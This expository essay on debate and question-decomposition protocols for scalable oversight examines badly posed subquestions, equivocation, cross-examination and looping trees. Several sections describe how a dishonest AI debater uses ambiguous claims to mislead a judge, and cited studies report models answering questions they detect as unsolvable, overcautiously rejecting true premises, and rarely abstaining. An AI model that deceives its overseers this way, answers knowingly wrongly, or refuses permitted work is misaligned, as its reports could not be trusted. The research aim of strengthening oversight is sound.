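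The added question serves much the same purpose as an implication statement, but it is a weaker test. The judge decides only which answer the claims support better, so one answer wins even if both are wrong. Barnes and Christiano compare answers on purpose, because they consider it notoriously unclear what makes a claim "true". As a result, the induction doesn't apply to a tree with such a step unless the judge also requires the winning answer to follow from the claims.

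The repair moves the problem to a new question, so it helps only if that question is easier than the old one. When Bob disputes the misleading suggestion, Alice can respond with more claims that are true but misleading, and that round needs its own added question. Unlike the Tortoise's premises, each round can bring in new information. For example, Bob can point out that a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, which Alice left out. The dispute may then narrow to something the judge can see directly. But the judge may still find Alice's suggestion as natural at the bottom of the tree as at the top, and the added question does not protect against that.

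A true answer can mislead even when it follows from its children. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" entails "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%". Most readers take the longer sentence to mean that tariffs for other countries may go up, which the premise does not support. The leaf is correct, the step is sound and the root is true as worded, but the reader forms an unsupported belief.

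Chan and colleagues doubt that a simple addition to the logical check would help. A stricter test might reject inferences that people reasonably accept, for instance that if a central bank might raise interest rates, it also might not. Showing readers the derivation helps only if they study it and notice the problem. Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list what people are likely to infer from a claim. A formal checker would then test each inference against the evidence, and each failure would lower the claim's score. This makes a claim's suggestions explicit and checkable, as adding a child does for a missing premise, but it covers only the suggestions that the model lists.

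Numerical claims cause less trouble because readers have less to infer beyond the numbers. *SoK* cites VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data. In a test, VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

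## Subquestions that are badly posed

The induction proves that each answer is correct, working from the leaves to the root. Correctness has to make sense for every question in the tree, so the proof assumes that the questions are well posed. Questions about sums of money usually are, but many others aren't. Some ask about a thing that doesn't exist, some use a word with no sharp boundary, some leave out a necessary detail, and some call for a value judgment without giving a standard. A judge given such a question will usually answer it anyway, and the answer will be used in the step above like any other.

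### Questions about something that doesn't exist

Suppose the councillor is planning next year's budget, and the library has no lift:

- Does the budget need money for lift repairs? (Yes)
  - Is the library's lift in working order? (No)

The lower question presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is a lift. The usual example in philosophy is "The present King of France is bald." According to Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), this means that there is exactly one King of France and that he is bald, so it is false. "The present King of France is not bald" is false if it means that there is a king who isn't bald, and true if it means only that there is no bald king.

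P. F. Strawson gave a different analysis in *On Referring* (1950). According to the philosophy index PhilPapers, in its entry on the *presuppositional account of descriptions*, he held that the sentence presupposes that there is a king rather than asserting it. If there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false.

On Russell's analysis, "No" is the correct answer about the lift, but the step is unsound because the lack of a working lift doesn't entail that there is a broken one. On Strawson's analysis, the lower question has no correct answer, so the induction has no correct answer to start from. The root is wrong in both cases. Tensmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell called the disagreement over the word "false" a purely verbal question. Either usage would work in a tree if the person judging the leaf and the person writing the step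 both followed it.

People don't seem to label statements about nonexistent things consistently. Abrusán and Szendrői, in *Experimenting with the king of France*, gave 33 English speakers a trivia quiz with buttons for "true", "false" and "can't say". Most responses to "The king of France is bald" and similar sentences were "false", and fewer than 20 percent were "can't say". But only 21 percent of responses to negated sentences, such as "The king of France isn't bald", were "true". Almost 72 percent were "true" for sentences like "The king of France is not married to Carla Bruni", where participants could draw on something they knew about the other person. The answer that reaches the parent may therefore depend on the question's wording and on what else the judge knows.

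The fix is to ask first whether the library has a lift, and to ask about its condition only if it does. This turns the two parts of Russell's analysis into separate questions, but it works only if somebody notices the presupposition.

Language models often don't notice that a question presupposes something false, or don't mention it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article proving the claim. Models that reason before they answer failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 percent when the request was a demand. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Wording matters in a tree because the person who writes a subquestion may already believe the answer that would support the parent,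 and may write the question as if that answer were true. Neutral wording gives the judge a better chance of objecting to a false presupposition.

Checking every presupposition can lead a model to reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found false presuppositions in only about 13 percent of 100 sampled real questions to chatbots. On a set of artificial questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94 percent of the false presuppositions but also 24 percent of the true ones. At those rates, if each question had one presupposition and 13 percent were false, more than six in ten rejections would be mistakes. On questions about cancer, the model rejected 69 percent of the true presuppositions.

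Wang and colleagues conclude that simply answering the question works best overall. A tree of subquestions may justify more caution. If a judge wrongly refuses a question, the branch stays unresolved, which wastes work but doesn't certify a wrong answer at the root. "Correcting" a true presupposition does more harm, because the correction is a false answer that the parent question may use.

Models also refuse too rarely. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer, for instance because of a false premise or a missing detail. Training models to reason made them 24 percent less likely to abstain, on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still answer it.

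### Words with no sharp boundary

A vague word such as "busy" has clear cases and borderline cases, with no definite boundary between them. Chaining many small steps can therefore produce an absurd result. A library with 1,000 visitors a day is busy. If one with 1,000 is busy, so is one with 999, and if one with 999 is busy, so is one with 998. After a thousand such steps, we conclude that a library with no visitors is busy.

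This is a version of the sorites paradox. Each step is an ordinary use of modus ponens, so the fault must lie in the leaves, although each one looks true. Some philosophers think that one of the thousand "if" statements is false and that nobody can know which. Others think some of them are neither true nor false. A judge who sees one leaf at a time will probably accept them all.

In practice, a judge who has to answer yes or no in a borderline case picks one, and the answer passed to the parent doesn't show that the other was just as reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study this problem in ratings of AI output for qualities such as "toxicity". They compare forcing raters to pick one answer with letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable. They also tested five commercial models as judges of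 toxicity. The usual method of choosing a judge assumes one correct rating per item, and it selected a model that performed 34 percent worse than the one their method selected.

An evaluator can replace a vague word in a subquestion with a number, for example by asking whether a library has more than 300 visitors a day. That question is well posed, but somebody has to justify the number 300. Alternatively, the evaluator can pass every reasonable answer up to the parent question and work out the parent's answer for each combination. If the result is always the same, the vagueness did no harm. With this method, the induction shows only that each list of answers includes every reasonable one. The lists can grow on the way up, and the root may end with both "yes" and "no".

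### Details that the question leaves out

"What did the chairs cost?" may mean the price with or without sales tax. A judge who doesn't notice the ambiguity will assume one meaning and look up that figure, so the parent may receive a correct answer to a different question.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how vague questions affect AI agents that search for sources and write research reports. They removed information such as the period or the exact technical term from detailed questions, for example by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs", a class of drugs, with "pain relievers". The resulting reports covered less of what the original question asked for, but the cited documents supported the reports' claims about as often as before. A judge who checks such a report citation by citation would therefore miss the gaps in coverage.

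The agents usually didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they tended to state an assumption and carry on instead of asking the user. In three of four comparisons, the reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those whose agents noticed nothing, perhaps because the agents noticed only the most serious gaps. A stated assumption is still useful in a tree if it is passed up with the answer, because the step's judge can then check whether it matches what the parent needs.

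Asking the user would be safer, but models differ greatly in how often they do so. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43 percent of the way through its work and Claude 50 percent. By then, an agent that builds a tree could have several levels that rest on a wrong guess.

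### Questions of value without a standard

The councillor may also ask whether the renovation was worth the money. One judge might consider the number of new visitors, and another what else the town could have bought. If each reports only "yes" or "no", the parent combines verdicts that rest on different standards. Guerdan and colleagues note that raters can disagree about toxicity in the same way, because what counts as toxic depends on cultural context.

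Taking a vote gives each question a definite answer but can make a step unsound. Suppose three councillors agree that the renovation was worthwhile only if it was both necessary and fairly priced. The first thinks it was both, the second only necessary, and the third only fairly priced. Two of the three say yes to each subquestion, so the step returns yes. But only the first councillor thinks the renovation was worthwhile. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

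The evaluator can instead put the standard into the question, for example "Did the renovation cost less than $10 per additional visitor?" A judge can answer that by looking at records. The disagreement is then about whether this is the right standard, and the tree's users can settle that within the tree only if they agree on some further standard.

### Correct answers that the parent can't use

One question in the library tree, "Did the town buy any other furniture?", is well posed only if the answer is no. If the town also bought a lamp, "Yes" is correct, but the step can't add "Yes" to three prices. The question should be "What did the town spend on other furniture?", and the answer in the original tree would be $0. Similarly, "Less than $3,000" would be a correct but useless answer to the question about chairs. Whoever writes a subquestion therefore has to consider what the step will do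 with every possible answer.

A subquestion can also return a correct probability that is the wrong number for the parent. Suppose exactly one of two invoices is genuine, and nobody can tell which. The correct probability for each is 50 percent. If the parent asks whether both are genuine and the step multiplies the two probabilities as if the invoices were independent, it returns 25 percent instead of 0. If the parent asks whether at least one is genuine, the same assumption gives 75 percent instead of 100.

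Barnes and Christiano met this problem in debates. A dishonest debater makes two claims that together refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good reasons to trust that answer, and so knows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which. Giving each claim 50 percent hides this knowledge. Their repair is to condition each answer on the answers that the debater who wrote the questions has already given. The honest debater then gives A 50 percent, and gives B 0 percent on the assumption that A is true. The step uses the rule

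P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.5 × 0 = 0.

With more claims, each factor is conditioned on all the earlier ones, so local checks save less work. In the dishonest argument with 1,024 leaves, one of which is false, each leaf has a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true, and multiplying these gives about 37 percent for the whole argument. With conditioning, the factors are 1,023/1,024, then 1,022/1,023, and so on down to 1/2 and finally 0. The product is correct, but the 0 appears only at the last leaf, where the judge has to know that the argument contains a false leaf and assume that the other 1,023 are true.

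### Asking which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano also use the King of France to explain why their judge decides which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. If one debater says that the lift isn't working and the other says that the library has no lift, the judge can prefer the second answer without deciding whether the first is false. Comparing answers also helps with vague words, since "busy on Saturdays" may be a better answer than "busy".

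One problem is that "better" combines several qualities. In the earlier rules by Barnes and colleagues, the judge decides whether a claim with an objection attached is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Accuracy and helpfulness can conflict. In the chairs example, the answer "Between $0 and $10,000" is accurate, while "$2,500" is slightly wrong but much more helpful.

Another cost is that better answers to the children don't guarantee a better answer to the parent, even when "better" simply means closer to the true number. The chairs cost $2,400 and the tables $3,500, which makes $5,900:

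| | Chairs | Tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | $2,400 | $3,500 | $5,900 |
| Alice | $2,600 | $3,700 | $6,300 |
| Bob | $2,100 | $3,800 | $5,900 |

Alice is closer on both subquestions, but Bob's errors cancel and his total is exactly right. An induction on "this is the better answer" therefore fails at the first step. The induction works if one of the two answers to each question is correct and the judge always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, because the better answer is then the correct one. But this requires every question to have a correct answer, and comparing answers was meant to avoid that requirement.

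Barnes and colleagues instead tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, and they want honesty to be the best strategy under that assumption. If it is, they argue, it doesn't matter how the judge decides between two liars. They add that ignoring this case may be a problem in training, where a model may need to be rewarded for becoming less dishonest before it can become honest.

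Comparing answers also requires an adjustment when the answers are probabilities. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 percent will look better than an honest one 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by giving their honest probabilities. With logarithmic scoring, for example, the overconfident debater scores 0.02 points higher than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points lower when it is false.

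### Letting someone settle what the question means

Comparing answers doesn't help much if the debaters disagree about what the question is. Barnes and colleagues didn't realize that several of their physics puzzles were underspecified until they tried to build dishonest arguments and discovered a reasonable case for another answer. So trying to defend a wrong answer may be a good way to test a question before using it.

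Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person who gives final answers when debaters ask what the original question means. In one earlier puzzle, the question was which of two pipes squirts water farther. The distances had to be equal without friction but might differ with it, so a debater could ask whether to ignore friction. The definer knows about as much physics as the judge and can read other puzzles from the same set to learn which simplifications are usual, but doesn't see the debate or the answer.

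Keeping the debate from the definer makes it harder for them to favor one side, but they may not see why a distinction matters, and the debaters have to think of the right questions themselves. The method also takes another person's time, and the ruling may differ from what the person who asked the question had in mind. Barnes and Christiano thought such ambiguity came mostly from using puzzles from a book. In ordinary use, the person who asked could often act as the definer, though someone who doesn't yet know the subject may be unable to say which version of the question they need answered. The definer rules only on the original question, so a debater can still use a word in different senses in different claims.

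## Words that change meaning between levels

A judge can answer a well-posed question correctly and still lead to an error in the step above it, because that step may use the same words in a different sense. The induction assumes that when a child establishes a sentence and its parent's step uses it, the sentence has the same definite sense in both places.

The condition is a little stricter than necessary. Suppose a judge takes the range in "the primes up to 10" to include 10, and in the step above the range excludes 10. Both readings give four primes, because 10 isn't prime, so the mismatch doesn't change the answer. But to know that a mismatch is harmless, someone has to notice it and work out the answer on both readings.

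An argument that relies on such a shift commits the fallacy of equivocation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as exploiting the ambiguity of a term that occurs at least twice. Lander University's *Four Term Fallacy* gives an example: a poor lesson is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a good lesson, so a poor lesson is better than a good one. "Better than nothing" compares the poor lesson with having no lesson, while "nothing is better" means that there isn't anything better than a good lesson. A reader who sees both premises together soon suspects a trick, but in a decomposition tree the premises may go to different judges.

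### A claim with two readings

Barnes and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can use an ambiguous claim, X, to defend a false answer, Y. The debater claims both X and "X implies Y", but X has two readings. One reading is true but doesn't imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater defends the true reading, and if the opponent disputes the implication, the debater switches to the false one. This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

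One of their examples is about primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are only 4. The debater says that 3 of them go up to 5, which is true (2, 3 and 5), and that 2 are between 5 and 10. Everything now depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5:

| Reading | "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10" | "3 up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10 make 5 up to 10" |
|---|---|---|
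| 5 included | True (5 and 7) | False, since 5 is in both ranges |
| 5 excluded | False (only 7) | True |

The judge of the subquestion can list 5 and 7 and approve the answer 2, while the judge of the step sees a range cut in two and can approve the addition. The root answer is then wrong, even though both judges read the wording sensibly.

This can happen without dishonesty. People often resolve an ambiguity by choosing the reading that makes a sentence sensible and true. If two judges do this separately for different parts of the tree, they can easily choose incompatible readings.

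The theorem still holds under any single reading. If Y is false under that reading, X and "X implies Y" can't both be true, so a judge who sticks to it will find a mistake in either the leaf or the step. The guarantee fails only when judges use different readings to check different parts of the tree. A question with no correct answer under any reading is a separate problem.

Language models differ greatly in how well they resist equivocation. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) presented models with up to three fallacious arguments against correct answers the models had given. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-405B avoided the wrong answer in 19 percent of the equivocation trials, compared with an average of 70 percent across ten kinds of fallacy. DeepSeek-V3 avoided it in 92 percent, slightly above its average. Both models date from 2024. The arguments also used invented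 facts, so ambiguity may not have caused all the errors.

### The displacement of an iceberg

The problem came up in the physics debates at OpenAI, in an example about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower, its displacement increases, and the tub overflows. Here X is "The displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "The water spills over".

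Suppose the iceberg consists of one cubic meter of ice, weighing 900 kilograms, and a 0.1-cubic-meter air bubble below the waterline. Like the melting ice cube earlier, the iceberg displaces its own weight in water, which here is 0.9 cubic meters. At first, 0.8 cubic meters of ice and 0.1 cubic meters of air make up that volume. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 0.9 cubic meters of it are below the surface.

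If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement has increased from 0.8 to 0.9 cubic meters, and X is true. But the water level depends on the total displacement, which is still 0.9, so nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would raise the water level, but its displacement has not increased.

Barnes and colleagues point out that "the displacement due to the iceberg" has several other readings. It can mean the volume of ice under the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. The second is larger because it also includes the space occupied by air. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the force the iceberg exerts downward, which differs slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The displaced substance can be air as well as water. A claim about displacement could be right or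 wrong depending on any of these choices.

### Short messages and many readings

The rules of these debates limited a claim and its two to four supporting claims to 250 characters in total, or roughly 40 words. A debater who explained what "displacement" meant would have had little room for anything else. Exposing the shift takes even more words, because the opponent has to point out both that the debater first needed the total displacement to increase and that they are now defending only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this reply didn't work reliably. The judge also couldn't rule against everyone who said something ambiguous, because honest debaters do so too.

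A higher limit would make room for explanations, but that alone wouldn't let a judge see the rest of the tree. In the AXRP interview, Barnes said that someone who sees "the iceberg" in one context easily settles on a reading without realizing that it conflicts with another context. Someone has to look at both contexts together to notice the conflict.

If X has two readings, the opponent can ask which one the debater means. This becomes impractical as the number of readings grows. Twenty ambiguous words with two senses each produce 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or more than a million. An honest debater needs only one combination that makes the whole argument work, but an opponent has to show that none does.

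Barnes and colleagues give a more formal example in which the debaters argue about the result of a very long computation. The computer's memory is too large to describe to the judge in full, so the dishonest debater gives short descriptions of it at the start, middle and end of a stretch of the computation. If a description leaves 40 bits open, about a trillion states fit it. Many of the states that fit the middle description may follow from a possible start, and many others may lead to a possible end, even though no single state does both. The opponent knows that the stretch contains an error but can't say which half it is in. Asking about one bit at a time doesn't help enough, because the dishonest debater can keep choosing answers that suit whichever half the opponent challenges.

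### Shared definitions

The simplest fix is to define a term once and give the definition to everyone who uses it. In the prime-number example, "greater than 5 and at most 10" removes the ambiguity. Mathematical symbols are especially good for this, although someone can still translate a sentence into the wrong symbols.

Words can be ambiguous even when everyone refers to the same text. Barnes and colleagues let debaters number a piece of text and cite it by that number later, and the judge could trust that the number always stood for the same words. But if those words include "the iceberg", numbering them doesn't make them less ambiguous.

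Definitions also have to stay the same throughout the tree. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for industrial data that did not ensure this. One agent could use version 1 of the list of workstations while another used version 2, and agents could call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". An evaluator can guard against both problems by fixing one version for the whole tree and accepting only names on an agreed list.

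In programming, tests can measure how much shared definitions help, because they show whether separately written parts work together. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two AI agents write different functions of the same program component. If one agent takes "the records" to mean a list and the other takes it to mean a dictionary, in which each record is looked up by a key, their functions may each be correct for their own format but fail when combined. The combined code passed 58 percent of the tests when the agents had detailed descriptions that named the data format, and 25 percent when they had only the functions' names and inputs.

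Even with the detailed descriptions, dividing the work lowered the pass rate. A single agent writing the whole component passed 89 percent with the descriptions and 56 percent without them, about 30 points more than the two agents in each case. Ordinary agents might clash less often, because Chacón Sartori had told one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, and had hidden the code that sets up the shared data. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

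In a second experiment, another agent merged two halves that had been written without the detailed descriptions. When this agent received the full description, the merged code passed 89 percent of the tests, matching the result of one agent working alone. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves did not improve the result. The merging agent could see both halves and the definitions, and it may simply have rewritten much of the code. In a tree, this would mean having someone read several levels together, so local checks would save less work.

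A definition can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test of whether models could spot definitions that researchers had falsified. Every model missed the problem in 69 of them, and 62 of these had a structural fault, such as a missing part. For example, an altered definition of "conversational" no longer made clear that a user was talking to a system, so it could also apply to two systems talking to each other. The models apparently filled in the missing part from their broad knowledge. Two judges who fill in the same gap differently would both think they were following the shared definition.

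### Passing context down

An evaluator can show each judge where the question came from instead of defining every term in advance. A judge asked about primes "between 5 and 10" would probably exclude 5 after seeing that a neighboring question already covers the numbers up to 5.

AI agents often receive much less context than this. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant built from several agents, in which the main agent hands over a subtask in ordinary language and the subagent interprets it from its own context. This is flexible, but it depends on the main agent describing the task correctly. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates physics into computer-checkable mathematics. Its subagents can't read the main agent's conversation and have only the instructions, notes and files that the main agent selects.

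Such isolation saves reading, but the main agent has to foresee which details matter. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) gives the example of the coding agent Kimi Code rebuilding a software library. One subagent wrote the code and another wrote the tests, but they had not fully agreed on how the code's functions should be called. A test could then fail code that was correct as the first subagent understood it, or pass incorrect code because both subagents shared the same misunderstanding.

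Meaning can also shift gradually as a message passes from agent to agent. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a chain of agents that turned a technical product report into an advertisement in three stages. The finished advertisements regularly departed from the report's meaning. The researchers suspect this was because later agents couldn't consult the original report. The agents also had creative roles and no instruction to preserve the meaning, so a chain of careful judges might preserve it better.

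The relevant context to pass down can be short. In the earlier tree with a million leaves, a leaf has six questions above it, and adding the other nine children at each level brings the total to only 60. This is often enough when everyone is trying to agree on a meaning. It is less reliable against a dishonest debater, who can make the surrounding questions ambiguous too, and it would still leave out a definition on a distant branch.

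### Cross-examining a copy

Barnes wanted debaters to commit in advance to everything they would need to say. She told Filan that she first thought of having them write down all their claims at the beginning, but a debate could take far too many turns. A suggestion from Chelsea Voss led to a solution that secures the same commitment without requiring them to write everything down. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about what happened after it was saved.

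In the prime example, Bob asks the copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know whether Bob intends to attack the count or the addition, so it can't choose its answer to defeat the attack. If it says that 5 is excluded, Bob attacks the count, because 7 is then the only prime in the range. If it says that 5 is included, he attacks the addition, which counts 5 twice. If copies answer at random, Bob can ask several of them and show the judge a contradiction. When both answers are equally likely, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512.

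The iceberg debate works similarly. If the copy says that "displacement" refers only to the ice, the opponent can point out that an increase in displacement doesn't make the tub overflow. If it says that the air is included, the opponent can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If the copy refuses to choose, Barnes and colleagues hope that the opponent can rephrase the question, or quote the refusal to show that the debater is being evasive. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to use that claim later.

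The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges a debater chooses to quote. Saving a copy is easy with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that one can run several copies of a model or simply remove the earlier messages from its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking for a commitment.

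People can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggest that a teammate who has read only up to the disputed statement should answer instead. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. Alternatively, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debate can go back to the point where the term first came up, and the opponent can respond differently. That requires some good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

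An evaluator can use the same idea without a debate by asking the leaf's judge and the step's judge separately whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If their answers differ, the tree needs repair. However, somebody has to suspect that "between" is ambiguous before the evaluator can run this check.

### What cross-examination adds in theory

Computer scientists describe the power of a debate by the class of problems for which the best strategy is to give the correct answer, even though the judge has little time. For ordinary debate, this class is PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer could work out the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, storing only one transcript at a time.

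With cross-examination, the class becomes NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE and is probably larger. A problem in NEXP may have a solution too long for anyone to write down, but a computer given the solution could check it in exponential time.

Suppose a short rule describes a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points, and Alice claims that it can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points share a color. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask her for the colors of two linked points, but she can choose the second color to fit the first. With cross-examination, he asks a separate copy of Alice about each point. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so to answer consistently, Alice has to fix a coloring in advance. If no valid coloring exists, hers gives some linked pair the same color. Bob asks about that pair, and the judge only has to compare two answers.

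Cross-examination also deals with the vast number of possible readings this way. Alice never has to write out her reading in full, but the copies' answers commit her to one, and Bob can then look for where it fails.

### Doubts about cross-examination

The NEXP result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to predict how the copies will color 2<sup>100</sup> points and find a pair that clashes, which no real debater could do by brute force. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters have realistic limits, one can essentially trust only answers whose full argument a debater could write out. Cross-examination also doesn't help with their example of a dishonest argument that has one false leaf among 1,024. The debater making it doesn't know which leaf is false, so a copy of that debater can't reveal it.

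Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid assuming unlimited power by considering easier problems, which a computer can solve in a reasonable time if it can consult human judgment. In their protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the computation's length. But a person with enough time must be able to check the written argument, and the debaters must be able to predict human judgments very accurately.

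In 2019, Barnes and colleagues also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method, or that a dishonest debater might use it to cause confusion and force a draw. They were also worried that training might have no stable strategy to settle on, because a dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but the opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict their answers. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move.

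Honest debaters can also be inconsistent. A reader of the post pointed out that two honest teammates may well give different answers to a question that is obscure enough. The rules make this worse by letting a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The judge therefore has to decide whether a contradiction matters to the argument, and that depends on what the words mean.

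Combining cross-examination with newer forms of debate is still an open problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists it among its research questions for prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to avoid arguments with hidden flaws. In that protocol, the second player estimates how likely claims are to be true instead of making counterarguments, so the original form of cross-examination can't be used unchanged.

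## Trees that loop or never reach a leaf

Even with clear questions, sound steps and fixed meanings, the root's answer may be wrong if the tree never ends. The induction starts at the leaves. If a question has no leaf below it, every answer it relies on depends on further answers, so sound steps alone can't establish that any of them is correct.

The first line of the proof assumes that every downward path reaches a leaf after finitely many steps. Mathematicians call such a tree well-founded. If each question also has finitely many children, Kőnig's lemma shows that the whole tree is finite, so every height is finite.

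### Two claims that cite each other

Suppose the library's annual report and the town's ledger both say that the chairs cost $2,400. The councillor checks the report against the ledger, and the accountant checks the ledger against the report:

- Is the report's figure right? (Yes)
  - Is the ledger's figure right? (Yes)
    - Is the report's figure right? (Yes)
      - …

Both steps are locally sound. The two figures are the same, so each is right exactly when the other is. But the steps accept two different pairs of answers:

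| Report's figure right? | Ledger's figure right? | Do both steps pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

The local checks rule out only the pairs that disagree. To choose between the remaining two, somebody has to find the invoice, which would give the tree a leaf.

A loop can still determine the answer if only one set of answers passes. Suppose the library's yearly cost is $95,000 plus a tenth of the computer department's cost, and the computer department's cost is $40,000 plus a tenth of the library's. The only solution is $100,000 for the library and $50,000 for the computer department. The true costs satisfy both equations, so these must be the true costs. But a judge who looks at one step at a time can't know this, because it requires solving the equations together and seeing that there is no other solution.

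### A chain that never repeats

A tree can also go on forever without returning to an earlier question:

- Is 7 even? (Yes)
  - Is 9 even? (Yes)
    - Is 11 even? (Yes)
      - …

Each step is sound, because subtracting 2 from an even number leaves an even number. But every answer is wrong, and the tree has no leaf where a judge could find the mistake. If the evaluator had gone down to 5, 3 and 1 instead, the judge would have seen that 1 isn't even.

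This also breaks the argument that a debater can trace a wrong root to a wrong leaf. Bob can follow the wrong answers from 7 to 9 to 11 indefinitely without reaching anything that settles the dispute.

### Cyclic proofs

Logicians sometimes put loops into proofs on purpose. In an ordinary proof tree, every branch ends at a leaf, which is an axiom. In a cyclic proof, a branch may also end at a statement that occurs elsewhere in the proof, with a link back to that occurrence. Brotherston and Simpson (2010), in *Sequent calculi for induction and infinite descent*, call such a structure a pre-proof, because its conclusion may be false even though every inference in it is valid.

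*An Introduction to Cyclic Proofs* (Brotherston, 2018) gives a small example of a circular proof of a false statement F. The proof derives F from "F or F", and "F or F" from F, where it links back to its start. Both inferences are valid, but the loop makes no progress. Valid inferences guarantee only that if the conclusion is false, an infinite path of false statements leads down from it.

A good example is a proof that every natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) is even or odd. Any natural number *x* is either 0, which is even, or one more than some natural number *y*. In the second case, the proof links back to its original claim, this time about *y*. If *y* is even, *x* is odd, and if *y* is odd, *x* is even.

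This loop is legitimate because each time around it deals with a smaller number. If 7 were neither even nor odd, the same would be true of 6, then of 5, and so on down to 0, which is even. Any counterexample would produce an endless decreasing sequence of natural numbers, and no such sequence exists. Pierre de Fermat described this kind of argument in a letter of 1659 and called it infinite descent. He used it to show that no right triangle with whole-number sides has an area that is a square number, since any such triangle would lead to a smaller one.

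The general requirement, called the global trace condition, is that every infinite path through the proof has some quantity that shrinks infinitely often and, from some point on, never grows. Iosif and Serban explain in *A Complete Cyclic Proof System for Inductive Entailments in First Order Logic* that this prevents a counterexample from continuing along the path forever. The proof about even and odd numbers meets the condition because *x* shrinks each time around the loop, but the proof of F doesn't, because nothing in it shrinks.

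The condition has to cover every infinite path, because checking each loop separately can miss a problem. For example, two loops might start at the same statement, where one lowers *x* by 1 and raises *y* by 1, and the other does the reverse. Neither can repeat forever on its own, but a path that alternates between them can continue forever, going from *x* = 3 and *y* = 3 to *x* = 2 and *y* = 4 and back.

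Brotherston and Simpson prove that a computer can always determine whether a finite pre-proof meets the condition. They also suggest studying stricter conditions that would take less computation to check.

A cyclic proof that meets the condition is closely related to an ordinary induction. In *Unravelling Cyclic First-Order Arithmetic*, Leigh and Wehr (2025) show how to convert a cyclic proof of an arithmetic statement into an induction by unrolling its loops until the assumptions the induction needs are visible. It can be easier to search for the loop first. According to *Global Trace Condition for Injective Transition Graphs* (2026), looking for an infinite proof that meets the condition is a good, if counterintuitive, way to find a finite one.

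### HCH's unlimited depth

The definition of HCH allows the same kind of loop as the report and the ledger. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, so does his copy, and nobody ever works on it. The definition only requires the machine to answer as Hugh would. Hugh repeats whatever answer the machine gives him, so "yes" and "no" both satisfy the definition.

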